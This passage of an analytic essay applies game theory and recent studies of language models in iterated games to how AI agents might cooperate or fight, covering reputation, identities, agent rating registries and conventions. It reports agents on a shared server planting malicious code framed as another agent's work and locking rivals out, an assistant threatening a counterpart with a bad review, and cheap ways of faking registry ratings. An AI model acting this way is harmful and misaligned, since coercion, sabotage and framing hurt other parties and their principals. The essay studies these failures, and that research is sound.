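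| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

Defecting had saved the offender 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third, so many of these payments were probably large enough in theory. Yet the Claude pairs cooperated more often when the offender apologised without paying (9 of 16 pairs). Confusion may be one reason, since some Claude and Mistral agents described the option to defect as the cooperative one. The experiment shows that a payment doesn't guarantee cooperation between today's models. It doesn't show whether payments help, because the agents themselves chose whether to pay, and the experiment stopped after the next move, so no agent had a chance to become a repeat offender.

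### How language models play

Early studies gave mixed results. In 2025 Fontana and colleagues reported that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people typically do over 100 rounds. GPT-4 was far less forgiving. Elif Akata and colleagues found that it stopped cooperating for good after a single defection, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in 2025 and described Google's models as ruthless, OpenAI's as cooperative even when that hurt them, and Claude as the most forgiving.

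Such descriptions go out of date quickly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly over ten rounds. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative, at 71.5%. This is the model that settled 60% of its turf wars by force, so a high score in a game with two labelled options is weak evidence of how an agent behaves with administrator rights.

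Affonso calls the Claude models reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, because Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time straight after a defection and Gemini 3 Flash only 0.3%. These figures can't support the distinction, because tit-for-tat, a reciprocating strategy, also never cooperates straight after a defection. A grudge-holder differs by continuing to punish after the other side has returned to cooperating, which Affonso's measure does not isolate.

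Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defected in one-off games, but cooperated much more when there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner. Changing that chance to 70% or 90% made little difference. With their payoffs, the threshold for sustaining cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is 50%, so cooperation was sustainable at all three values and the result doesn't show that the models failed to grasp the theory. Comparing 40% with 60% would test that better.

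Remembering earlier rounds can also help agents cooperate, but a longer memory can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play for up to 500 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time when they could see no earlier rounds, and at least 99% of the time when they could see only the last one. With 80 rounds visible, five of the seven still cooperated all the time, but GPT-OSS-20B fell to 21%. Across the study's four games, longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

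The content of the memory seems to cause the loss of cooperation. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds of a trust game with invented cooperative ones, cooperation largely recovered. A long record preserves both an occasional defection and the retaliation it provoked, and each gives the models a reason to defect again. Forgetting works as a crude form of forgiveness, but an agent that remembers only two rounds would also fail to notice that a counterpart defects every tenth round.

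A history of mutual defection can also keep an agent from recognizing a counterpart that is willing to cooperate. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a small DeepSeek reasoning model played against fixed strategies. As mutual defections piled up, it increasingly mistook a tit-for-tat player for one that always defects, and so it kept defecting. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections the two opponents look identical. It could have told them apart by cooperating once and checking whether the opponent cooperated in the next round.

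Copies of one model can also all defect at once. Anthropic reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their rewards. It gives no figures or explanation. Perhaps the same reasoning led every copy to defect at the same moment. Reciprocity relies on an agent that was still cooperating to hold the defector to account, but here every agent had defected.

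### When there is too little to lose

In a one-off deal *w* is zero, so a grab carries no later penalty. The same is true if the agent starts each deal with no record of the last one. Anthropic points out that agents today have "no colleague who remembers them". A principal can fix this by keeping a log, but the log may no longer predict the counterpart's behavior if the counterpart's principal has since switched models. For example, a company used to bargaining with GPT-4o Mini would be badly prepared for GPT-5 Nano.

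A known last round makes cooperation harder to sustain, even when both parties remember every earlier round. Neither party can punish a defection in the last round, so each expects the other to defect then. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10–20% for people, so a counterpart could exploit it in that round.

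The argument does not always hold in the claim-or-yield game. Suppose both parties share for eight rounds, play the symmetric equilibrium in the last two, and agree that anyone who grabs early must yield from then on. A party that grabs in round 8 gains 2 but loses 1.2 in each of the last two rounds, so it ends up 0.4 worse off. No such punishment is possible in the prisoner's dilemma, because its only one-round equilibrium is for both to defect.

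Finally, one prize may be worth more than the whole relationship. With a 90% chance of another round, an offender loses 7.2 if play returns to the symmetric equilibrium. It gains half the prize by grabbing, so peace holds for prizes up to 14.4, which is 3.6 times the usual 4. Two assistants that have traded meeting slots fairly for a year might still fight over the one slot that decides a major contract. And if the prize includes the power to lock the other side out, as it did on the shared server, the offender need not fear retaliation.

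## Reputation among changing counterparts

An agent that sells a snowboard may never meet the buyer again, so a cheated buyer may have no chance to punish it in a later deal. Other agents can punish it if they hear what happened. This is *indirect reciprocity*, which means treating a counterpart according to how it treated others. It depends on *reputation*, which is what others know or believe about a party's past conduct and use to predict its next move.

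In the claim-or-yield game, suppose everyone shares with agents that have a clean record and plays the symmetric equilibrium against any agent that has grabbed from a sharer. If every counterpart reads the record, an agent that grabs from a sharer loses 0.8 in each later encounter, as it did between regular partners, so the threshold is still a 71% chance of another encounter.

Counterparts that don't read the record weaken this deterrent quickly. Suppose a share *s* of them read it, and an offender can tell which ones. It gets 1.2 from each reader and takes 4 from everyone else, which averages 4 − 2.8*s*. If *w* is the chance of another encounter, sharing is at least as good as grabbing when

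2 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*(4 − 2.8*s*), or *s* × *w* ≥ 71%.

If the chance of another encounter is 90%, about four in five counterparts have to read the record. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that the classic models often avoid this difficulty by assuming a central monitor.

### Telling punishment from aggression

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a record called *image scoring*. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and one of them can give up a small benefit to give the other a larger one. Helping raises a player's score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Players help those with good scores.

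The score reflects what a player did but not to whom, so players can punish the wrong party. Suppose agent C claims the whole prize from D, who was sharing. B meets C next, has read C's record, and claims instead of sharing. Then E meets B. The table compares image scoring with two richer rules, using the definitions in *Tit for Tattling* (2022). Under *standing*, an agent loses its good reputation only by acting against someone who has a good reputation. Under *stern judging*, an agent also loses its good reputation by being generous to someone with a bad one.

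| Event | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| C grabs from D | C is bad | C is bad | C is bad |
| B claims against C | B is bad | B is good | B is good |
| E meets B | E claims, and is now bad too | E shares | E shares |
| F shares with C | F is good | F is good | F is bad |

Under image scoring, E punishes B for punishing C, and the next agent to read E's record will punish E. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious. B could protect its score by sharing with C, but if everyone did that, nobody would punish C. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this dilemma the Achilles heel of image scoring.

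In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared thousands of rules and found eight that sustain cooperation especially well, now known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, a good player that refuses to help a bad one keeps its good reputation. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, their analysis found standing rules more successful than scoring in most cases. Agents may also be able to learn such rules. In simulations reported in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that always defected at first could learn each of the eight.

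Standing needs more information than image scoring. To judge B's claim against C, E has to know whether C was in bad standing, which depends on what C did to D and whether D deserved it. One false entry in that chain can make a justified punishment count as an offence. In Anthropic's turf war, some agents planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Applying a standing rule on that server would have left the attacker in good standing and put the agent whose name was on the code in bad standing.

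People don't seem to apply the theorists' rules strictly. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people to judge everyday scenarios and found that they rated a justified refusal as neither good nor bad. That may be good enough, as *The evolution of conditional moral assessment* proposes nearly the same rule, which is to score players as usual when they meet someone good and make no assessment when they meet someone bad. Under this rule, B's claim against C would go unscored, and E would have no reason to punish B. Standing also hasn't proved superior in experiments with people, and *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) attributes this to imperfect information and gossip.

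Language models judge cooperation somewhat like people do. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), all the models tested except Llama 2 7B approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They differed over refusing a bad recipient, so a reputation system that used several of them as judges might approve of such a refusal one day and condemn it the next. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a three-player version. Both were often too tolerant of players who helped cheats, which would let players that always defect spread. They became stricter when the prompt said the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding. An operator can therefore adjust the norm fairly easily, but agents with different prompts may judge the same record differently.

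### When a bad name pays

These rules assume that a bad reputation hurts whoever has it. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to a known defector is to defect. In the claim-or-yield game, however, the best reply to a party that is sure to claim is to yield. An agent known for always claiming gets 4 from every counterpart that believes its reputation, and an agent known for always yielding gets nothing. The reputation does not have to be very convincing, because a counterpart should yield once it thinks the chance of facing a claim is above 40%, the equilibrium rate.

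An agent may therefore fight only to make later counterparts yield. Suppose agent A expects its counterpart to claim. A loses 3 if it also claims and nothing if it yields. But if later counterparts hear about the fight and yield, A gets 4 from each of them instead of the usual 1.2. That is an extra 2.8 per counterpart, so two of them are enough to outweigh the loss of 3.

A can have reason to protect its reputation even when everyone knows which encounter will be its last, if its counterparts have a little doubt about its preferences. Without that doubt, A would have no reputation to protect in the last encounter, and the reasoning about known last rounds would then undermine its reputation in every earlier one. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), showed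 this for an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. If the competitors think there is even a small chance that the firm prefers a price war to sharing the market, a firm that would rather share gains by fighting early on, so that later competitors take it for one that prefers to fight. Early competitors expect this and mostly stay away, so the firm may rarely have to fight.

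It is reasonable to doubt whether an AI agent will ever back down, because some are instructed not to. If only one side has a reputation for toughness, the result can be peaceful, but the other side gets nothing. If both sides try to look tough, they may hold out for a long time.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two parties dividing a prize. Each has some chance of being obstinate, meaning it insists on a fixed share forever. An ordinary party can pretend to be obstinate and wait for the other to give in. Reputation forms within a single negotiation, because each party looks more likely to be obstinate the longer it holds out.

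Suppose both sides demand 70% of a prize that loses about 10% of its value with each day of delay. A side that gives in gets 30%. If it waits a day, it loses about a tenth of that, or 3 points, but it gains 40 points if the other side gives in that day. Waiting and giving in are therefore equally good for it when the other side's chance of giving in is 3/40, or 7.5% a day. In equilibrium both give in at that rate, so the first concession by either side comes after about a week on average. Each ordinary party can expect only the 30% it would have got by giving in at once, compared with 50% from an even split on the first day.

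If 5% of parties are truly obstinate, all the ordinary ones will have conceded after about 40 days. Any pair still holding out consists of two obstinate parties that will never agree, and both get nothing. This happens in one pair in 400, or about one in 11 if 30% of parties are obstinate.

Abreu and Gul also show that the delay disappears as obstinate parties become extremely rare, if the parties can choose among many demands. Obstinate AI agents may not be that rare, because a principal can make an agent obstinate with one line in its prompt. The assistant told to hold its slot in the scheduling experiment was obstinate in this sense, and its counterpart could not tell that from a bluff without reading the prompt.

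### What a record should reward

A record supports restraint only if it makes claiming unprofitable even for an agent that others are afraid to resist. The standing rule does not ensure this. Suppose C is known for always claiming. B gets 0 by yielding to C and −3 by claiming too. B keeps its good reputation either way, so it yields, and C gets 4.

Stern judging gives B a reason to resist, because giving in to C would damage B's own record. If B expects nine more encounters, it would lose 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 from a bad record, more than the 3 it loses by fighting. But this rule deters aggression by forcing victims to fight. It would also blacklist an agent for giving in to a threat it could not resist.

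Walking away is a better option when the parties can do it. If B can refuse to deal with C, and both then get nothing, B does no worse than by yielding. C gets 0 instead of 4, so it gains nothing by being tough, and B doesn't have to fight. Trading agents can usually walk away if other buyers or sellers are available, but coding agents stuck on the same server can't, and neither can two team leads who have to meet.

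The most useful record would therefore give credit for sharing with counterparts in good standing, and would not penalise an agent for refusing to deal with an offender. It would also let an offender regain good standing by making amends, because otherwise an agent with a ruined record has no reason to stop grabbing. It should not give credit for the share an agent won. Principals may want to know this when they choose an agent, but publishing it as a mark of quality would show counterparts which agents to yield to.

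### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the first study to compare reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation among language models. It used six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and paired it with every other model as well as with itself. They made the models play four games:

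- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers name prices from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the cheaper seller takes an extra $2 from the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

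In the repetition condition, the models kept the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round. In the two reputation conditions, the chance was the same but partners changed every round. One condition gave the models a simple record of what had happened in a counterpart's last three rounds. The other gave them a detailed record, which added the histories of the counterpart's past partners and of those partners' own past partners.

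The last two mechanisms applied to a single game. A *mediator* plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan announced in advance, such as "cooperate if everybody delegates, otherwise defect". A *contract* sets payments between the players that depend on their actions, and takes effect only if all of them sign. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

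The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate fully.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not run |
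| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not run |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was clearly worse than repetition in every game, and in the traveller's dilemma it did no better than having no mechanism. Mediators and contracts did best, but both need someone to carry them out.

The "after selection" column comes from a simulation of users switching to better-performing models. It starts with equal numbers of each model, and over 1,000 steps the models that score above average become more common and the others become rarer. With no mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated much, and the average score falls from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that fail to cooperate become rarer instead, and the average score rises to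 almost 1.

This is encouraging, especially for repetition, which needs no outside enforcer. But the simulated users could choose only among the six set-ups, none of which used a model trained to exploit cooperative partners. The researchers left reputation out because the simulation needs a score for each pairing of models, and under reputation an agent's result depends on a series of partners. It is therefore unknown whether selection would improve results under reputation or make them worse.

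### Why more detail did not help

According to the theory of standing, the detailed record should have helped, because it lets an agent check whether a past defection was justified. Tewolde and colleagues use a standing rule that needs this information to prove that cooperation can be stable under reputation. But their proof also requires complete histories, and the experiment cut them off after three rounds. An agent might therefore see that B had defected against C but not the earlier offence that justified it.

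The models also made poor use of the histories they could see. They defected 80–100% of the time against counterparts that had defected in the previous round. If they did so regardless of why the counterpart had defected, they were using image scoring, and punishing a defector would have given the punisher a bad record too. They even cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. They hardly ever mentioned reciprocity in their stated reasoning, but they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases.

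Bad records also accumulated from the start. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected 50–100% of the time. With changing partners, a few early defectors can spoil many agents' records. The researchers gave the models no shared rule for judging one another, and a version with an explicit norm might work better. They also suggest that the histories, which the prompt presented as nested lists of who had played whom, may have been hard to follow.

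The evidence that a more detailed record does harm is weaker than the averages suggest. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two records comes from the trust game. The researchers also tested five combinations of history length and chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, and the detailed record did better in two of them. They ran each condition only three times. The safer conclusion is that the models gained nothing from the extra detail.

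None of these games lets a player make threats. A player can fail to help, free-ride or undercut, but it can't say "agree, or I file the review". Any conclusion about coercive bargaining is therefore an inference, and probably an optimistic one about reputation. A defector's record makes others defect against it in the prisoner's dilemma, but could make them give in to it in a dispute where fighting is worse than surrender.

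### When agents can change names

A record of past conduct deters an agent only if the record stays with whoever earned it. An agent's operator can give it a new name, run a thousand copies of it, or put a different model behind a name that others trust.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how cooperation changes when players can change their names for free. In their model, randomly paired players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see the full history attached to each name. In every round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

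If names are permanent, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can freely take new names, an offender can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. All players could instead defect forever after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

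A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects in return. The newcomer's expected loss has to be large enough to deter players from cheating, changing names and starting again. If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to defect against about 58% of the newcomers they meet. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player ends up with a total payoff of about 9.5 instead of 10. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Established players punish genuine newcomers along with returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart.

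The dues are less wasteful in the claim-or-yield game, where newcomers could yield while the established agent claims. The pair still divides the full 4, whereas exploiting a cooperator in Friedman and Resnick's game reduces the pair's total from 2 to 1. With a 90% chance of another encounter, a renamed offender loses 1.8 on average by yielding once, less than the 2 it gained by grabbing. It loses 3.4 by yielding twice, so newcomers would have to yield in their first two encounters. But an operator with many agents could arrange for its newcomers to yield to its own established agents, and so keep what the newcomers give up. That is difficult under Friedman and Resnick's random pairing, but it might not be in an open market.

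Entry fees have a different drawback, since a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee would have to be about 111 units to deter a rich player from cheating and re-registering. A poor player, who earns only 10 units in an average stay, would never join. Among AI agents, a fee that deterred a large company would keep out hobbyists.

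Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each market. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Others can then see that the identifier is its owner's only one in that market without learning who the owner is. This requires a small amount of explicit verification, since someone has to check that applicants are distinct, but it doesn't require checking whether they are honest.

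For AI agents, the identifier should probably belong to the principal, who chooses both the model and the prompt and remains when either changes. A record attached to a model would combine the histories of agents with very different instructions, and in the scheduling experiment the same models were accommodating or coercive depending on their prompts. A record attached to a single agent disappears when its operator deletes the agent and starts a copy.

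Permanent names are still not enough if agents can choose which parts of their past to reveal. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) proves that cooperation then breaks down among players who expect to be around long enough, at least in games like the prisoner's dilemma where defecting always yields more in a single round. A longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain in ordinary repeated games, but it makes cooperation harder here because a bad record doesn't deter a player that can hide it.

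### Ratings in a working registry

Agents can already look up one another's records. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents, and its first registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. One registry lists agents' identities, another holds ratings from their clients, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings recorded on three blockchains up to 13 May. The registry for independent checks had not opened on any of the three.

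| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a deal | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers suspected of belonging to coordinated groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

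Inflating an agent's reputation costs little because most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is usually enough, and posting it costs only the transaction fee. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new wallet. Identities are also transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good reputation along with its registration.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as suspicious when their wallets had received their first funds from the same source. That is only circumstantial evidence, because one person or platform may fund wallets for many independent users. The lack of evidence that reviewers had made deals is harder to explain innocently. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had paid anyone by the method agents there normally use. The study does not show whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

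False ratings can also ruin a good record. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating. Anyone looking up an agent chooses which reviewers to count, and the registry averages their ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero for anyone who included the new reviewer. In the scheduling dispute, A could threaten B's principal with a bad review because the researchers had given it a special tool, but any agent in this registry can use the same threat to coerce any other, and on Base it can carry out the threat for less than a cent. Such threats can intimidate even genuine customers. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting it in return.

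The scores also mix different kinds of conduct. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 recorded revenue. An agent that relied on the plain average would treat high earnings as a sign of trustworthiness, although a counterpart can earn a lot by driving hard bargains.

The standard's designers did not intend the plain average as a measure of trust. They expected outside services to filter the reviewers, but no system for rating reviewers existed yet. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that nothing in the registry limits how much money a buying agent can risk based on a score.

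Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, and tying each rating to a payment or a completed task. A median would stop one extreme rating from wiping out a long record. Proof of payment would help less on its own, because an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back. So they also recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet, which again requires someone to work out which wallets belong to the same principal.

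## Shared conventions about who yields

A reputation system has to record what each agent did and work out who controls that agent. A *convention*, meaning a shared rule that each party wants to follow as long as the others do, can settle a dispute with far less information. Drivers who keep to the right can pass each other without knowing anything about one another. In the claim-or-yield game, a visible difference between the parties, such as who arrived first or who already holds the prize, can determine who claims and who yields.

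### The owner claims and the newcomer yields

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied contests between animals in which one finds a prize before the other, and arriving first affects neither the odds of winning a fight nor the value of the prize. Under the rule they studied, the first to arrive claims the prize and the other yields.

Neither side gains by departing from the rule, because a party does best to claim when the other will yield and to yield when the other will claim. If both follow the rule, they never fight, and a party that is the owner half of the time gets 2 on average. This equals what it would get by always sharing and exceeds the 1.2 from the symmetric equilibrium. A party that always claimed would get 4 from every newcomer but fight every owner, for an average of 0.5.

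The rule works even between strangers who will never meet again, and it needs no record or announcement. It still relies on an implicit threat, because the newcomer yields only if it expects the owner to fight. But the owner doesn't have to state the threat or prove it is serious, since the newcomer already expects owners to press their claims.

The opposite rule, that owners yield to newcomers, is just as stable in this game. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes, repeats Maynard Smith's example of the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, which leaves its hiding place when an intruder enters and looks for another place to hide. But if A thinks owners should claim and B thinks newcomers should, both claim whenever A is the owner and both yield whenever B is. They fight in half of their encounters and average −0.5 each, which is much worse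 than having no rule.

In the office dispute, the assistants could agree that the first hold on the calendar stands, because each can see the other's hold. But that rule ignores who needs the slot more, and it rewards speed, so the assistants could race to reserve slots. One assistant could place holds on every 11:00 slot for the next year in a few seconds.

### When both sides think they were first

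Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when contestants have imperfect information about their roles. Suppose both contestants think they are the owner with probability *m*, and both think they are the newcomer with the same probability.

| What the parties believe | Probability | What happens | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on who was first | 1 − 2*m* | One claims and the other yields | 2 |
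| Both think they were first | *m* | They fight | −3 |
| Both think they came second | *m* | They share | 2 |

The average is 2(1 − 2*m*) − 3*m* + 2*m* = 2 − 5*m*, which is above 1.2 only while *m* is below 16%. This threshold equals the rate of fights without any rule because only fights destroy value. No value is lost when each party mistakes the other for the owner.

The parties may keep following the rule after it has stopped helping them. Each thinks it is the owner half of the time, so when one does, the chance that its counterpart also claims is 2*m*. Claiming is the better choice while that chance is below 40%, or equivalently while *m* is below 20%. At *m* = 18%, each party does best by following the rule if the other does, yet they average 1.1 and would both be better off without the rule.

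The turf war between coding agents was probably well beyond this range, because each agent could easily think of the server as its own. The agents might have been able to use a log of start times to settle who was first, but only if they agreed on whether "first" meant receiving the order, starting the work, or having a program running.

### How a rule gets chosen

Even when many rules would work equally well, the parties have to pick the same one. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can often do this without talking, by choosing an option that stands out to both of them, which he called a *focal point*. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match an unknown partner, and 36 said heads. He then gave the partners conflicting interests. If both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both said tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they differed, they got nothing.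 Heads was still the most common choice, picked by 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs. Most Bs therefore chose the option with the smaller prize for them, presumably because they expected A to say heads.

Parties can also let chance decide. In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann described what game theorists now call a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each party does best by following its instruction from an outside signal, as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light is the usual example. A coin toss that decides who claims is another, and so is the ownership rule, which uses the order of arrival instead of a coin.

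Being faster doesn't help an agent win a coin toss. A coin toss also works when the agents take turns to speak, unlike drawing lots through announcements. For example, two agents could agree to use the last digit of tomorrow's lottery result to decide who yields. They would need to trust the lottery and settle beforehand which draw applies to which dispute.

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young models how bargaining customs arise when nobody designs them. Pairs of people, such as a landlord and a tenant, each demand a share of a crop. If the demands add up to more than the whole crop, both get nothing. Each person has heard about some earlier deals and makes the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally makes a mistake. A custom eventually forms and lasts until enough mistakes happen close together to overturn it.

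Suppose shares come in steps of 10% and the custom gives landlords 80%. A landlord who asks for 70% can still reach a deal with a tenant who demands 30%. He should ask for 70% once more than one in eight of the tenants he has heard about have demanded 30%, because demanding 80% would then get him nothing from those tenants and less than 70% on average. Under an even split, a landlord or tenant should lower their demand to 40% only when more than one in five counterparts they have heard about have demanded 60%, because 4/5 of 50 is 40. It therefore takes more mistakes to move the population away from the even split, and Young shows that over the long run the population spends most of its time near it.

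This holds if the two sides value the crop the same way and are equally well informed. A few mistakes are less likely to sway a side that hears about more deals, and that side ends up with a larger share. By the same logic, an agent that has read millions of past deals might have an advantage over one that remembers ten.

### Rules that always favour the same side

A convention can be stable without being fair. Suppose the rule is that the larger company's agent claims whatever is in dispute. The smaller company's agent does better in any single dispute by yielding than by fighting, so it yields every time and gets nothing.

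In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) found a limit to such conventions. A party that fights often risks its future gains, but one that will always have to yield has little to lose. Suppose the usual penalty of 10 for losing a fight comes entirely from being shut out of a market where the loser would have earned that much. An agent that expects to yield in every later dispute would have earned nothing there, so being shut out does it no harm. Fighting then gives it an even chance of winning 4, worth 2 on average, while yielding gives it 0. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

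He calls a difference between parties *divisive* if, from some point on, respecting it means that some of them will always lose. A rule that favours the young over the old is divisive because the old will never be young again, whereas the young can expect to benefit eventually from a rule that favours the old. First come, first served works if everyone is sometimes first, but becomes divisive if one company's agents are always faster. Respecting ownership also makes a prize more valuable, because the winner gets to keep it, which gives those who are excluded another reason to fight.

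Grafen's argument does not rule out every unfair convention. An agent that a convention always disadvantages may still keep yielding indefinitely if losing a fight would mean losing data or money it already has.

### Two reasonable ideas of fairness

Parties could try to avoid such outcomes by agreeing to be fair, but they may disagree about what fairness means. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game that can be recast as scheduling a meeting. Suppose a meeting at 11:00 is worth 4 to A's principal and 1 to B's, a meeting at 13:00 is worth 2 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing to either.

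| Option | A gets | B gets | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| 13:00 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Toss a coin between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

11:00 gives the most total benefit, 13:00 is best for whoever does worst, and the coin gives the largest product of the two gains, a standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. All three standards are impartial, meaning that swapping the names A and B wouldn't change them. If A insists on the first standard and B on the second, they miss the meeting even though neither is trying to cheat. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It doesn't arise when the dispute looks the same from both sides, because a fair coin then satisfies every impartial standard.

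Researchers trained pairs of simple learning agents, then matched them with strangers from other pairs. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the strangers usually cooperated. In lopsided games like the one in the table, strangers did slightly worse than training partners if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. In one game, an agent sometimes mistook its counterpart's fair-minded moves for cheating and punished them.

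Promising to fight only over an unfair split has the same problem. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on AI conflict considers agents that commit to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. In the claim-or-yield game, each side can already expect 1.2 and would want more than that, so any split between 30/70 and 70/30 could replace the fight. If both name the same split, neither carries out its threat, but if A names 60/40 in its own favour and B names an even split, both do.

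One answer is for agents to accept several standards. Stastny and colleagues built an agent that starts with one standard from a list. If it sees its counterpart following a different standard on the list, it picks again, and it punishes only conduct that fits no standard on its list. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

But an agent with a long list of acceptable standards will end up following the standard of an agent that accepts only one. Choosing a list is therefore much like playing the claim-or-yield game, with a short list as the claim and a long list as the yield, and two agents with short lists may clash. Every agent in the experiment also knew what each outcome was worth to the other. Without that knowledge, A could pass off a selfish demand as principled by exaggerating how much it needs 11:00.

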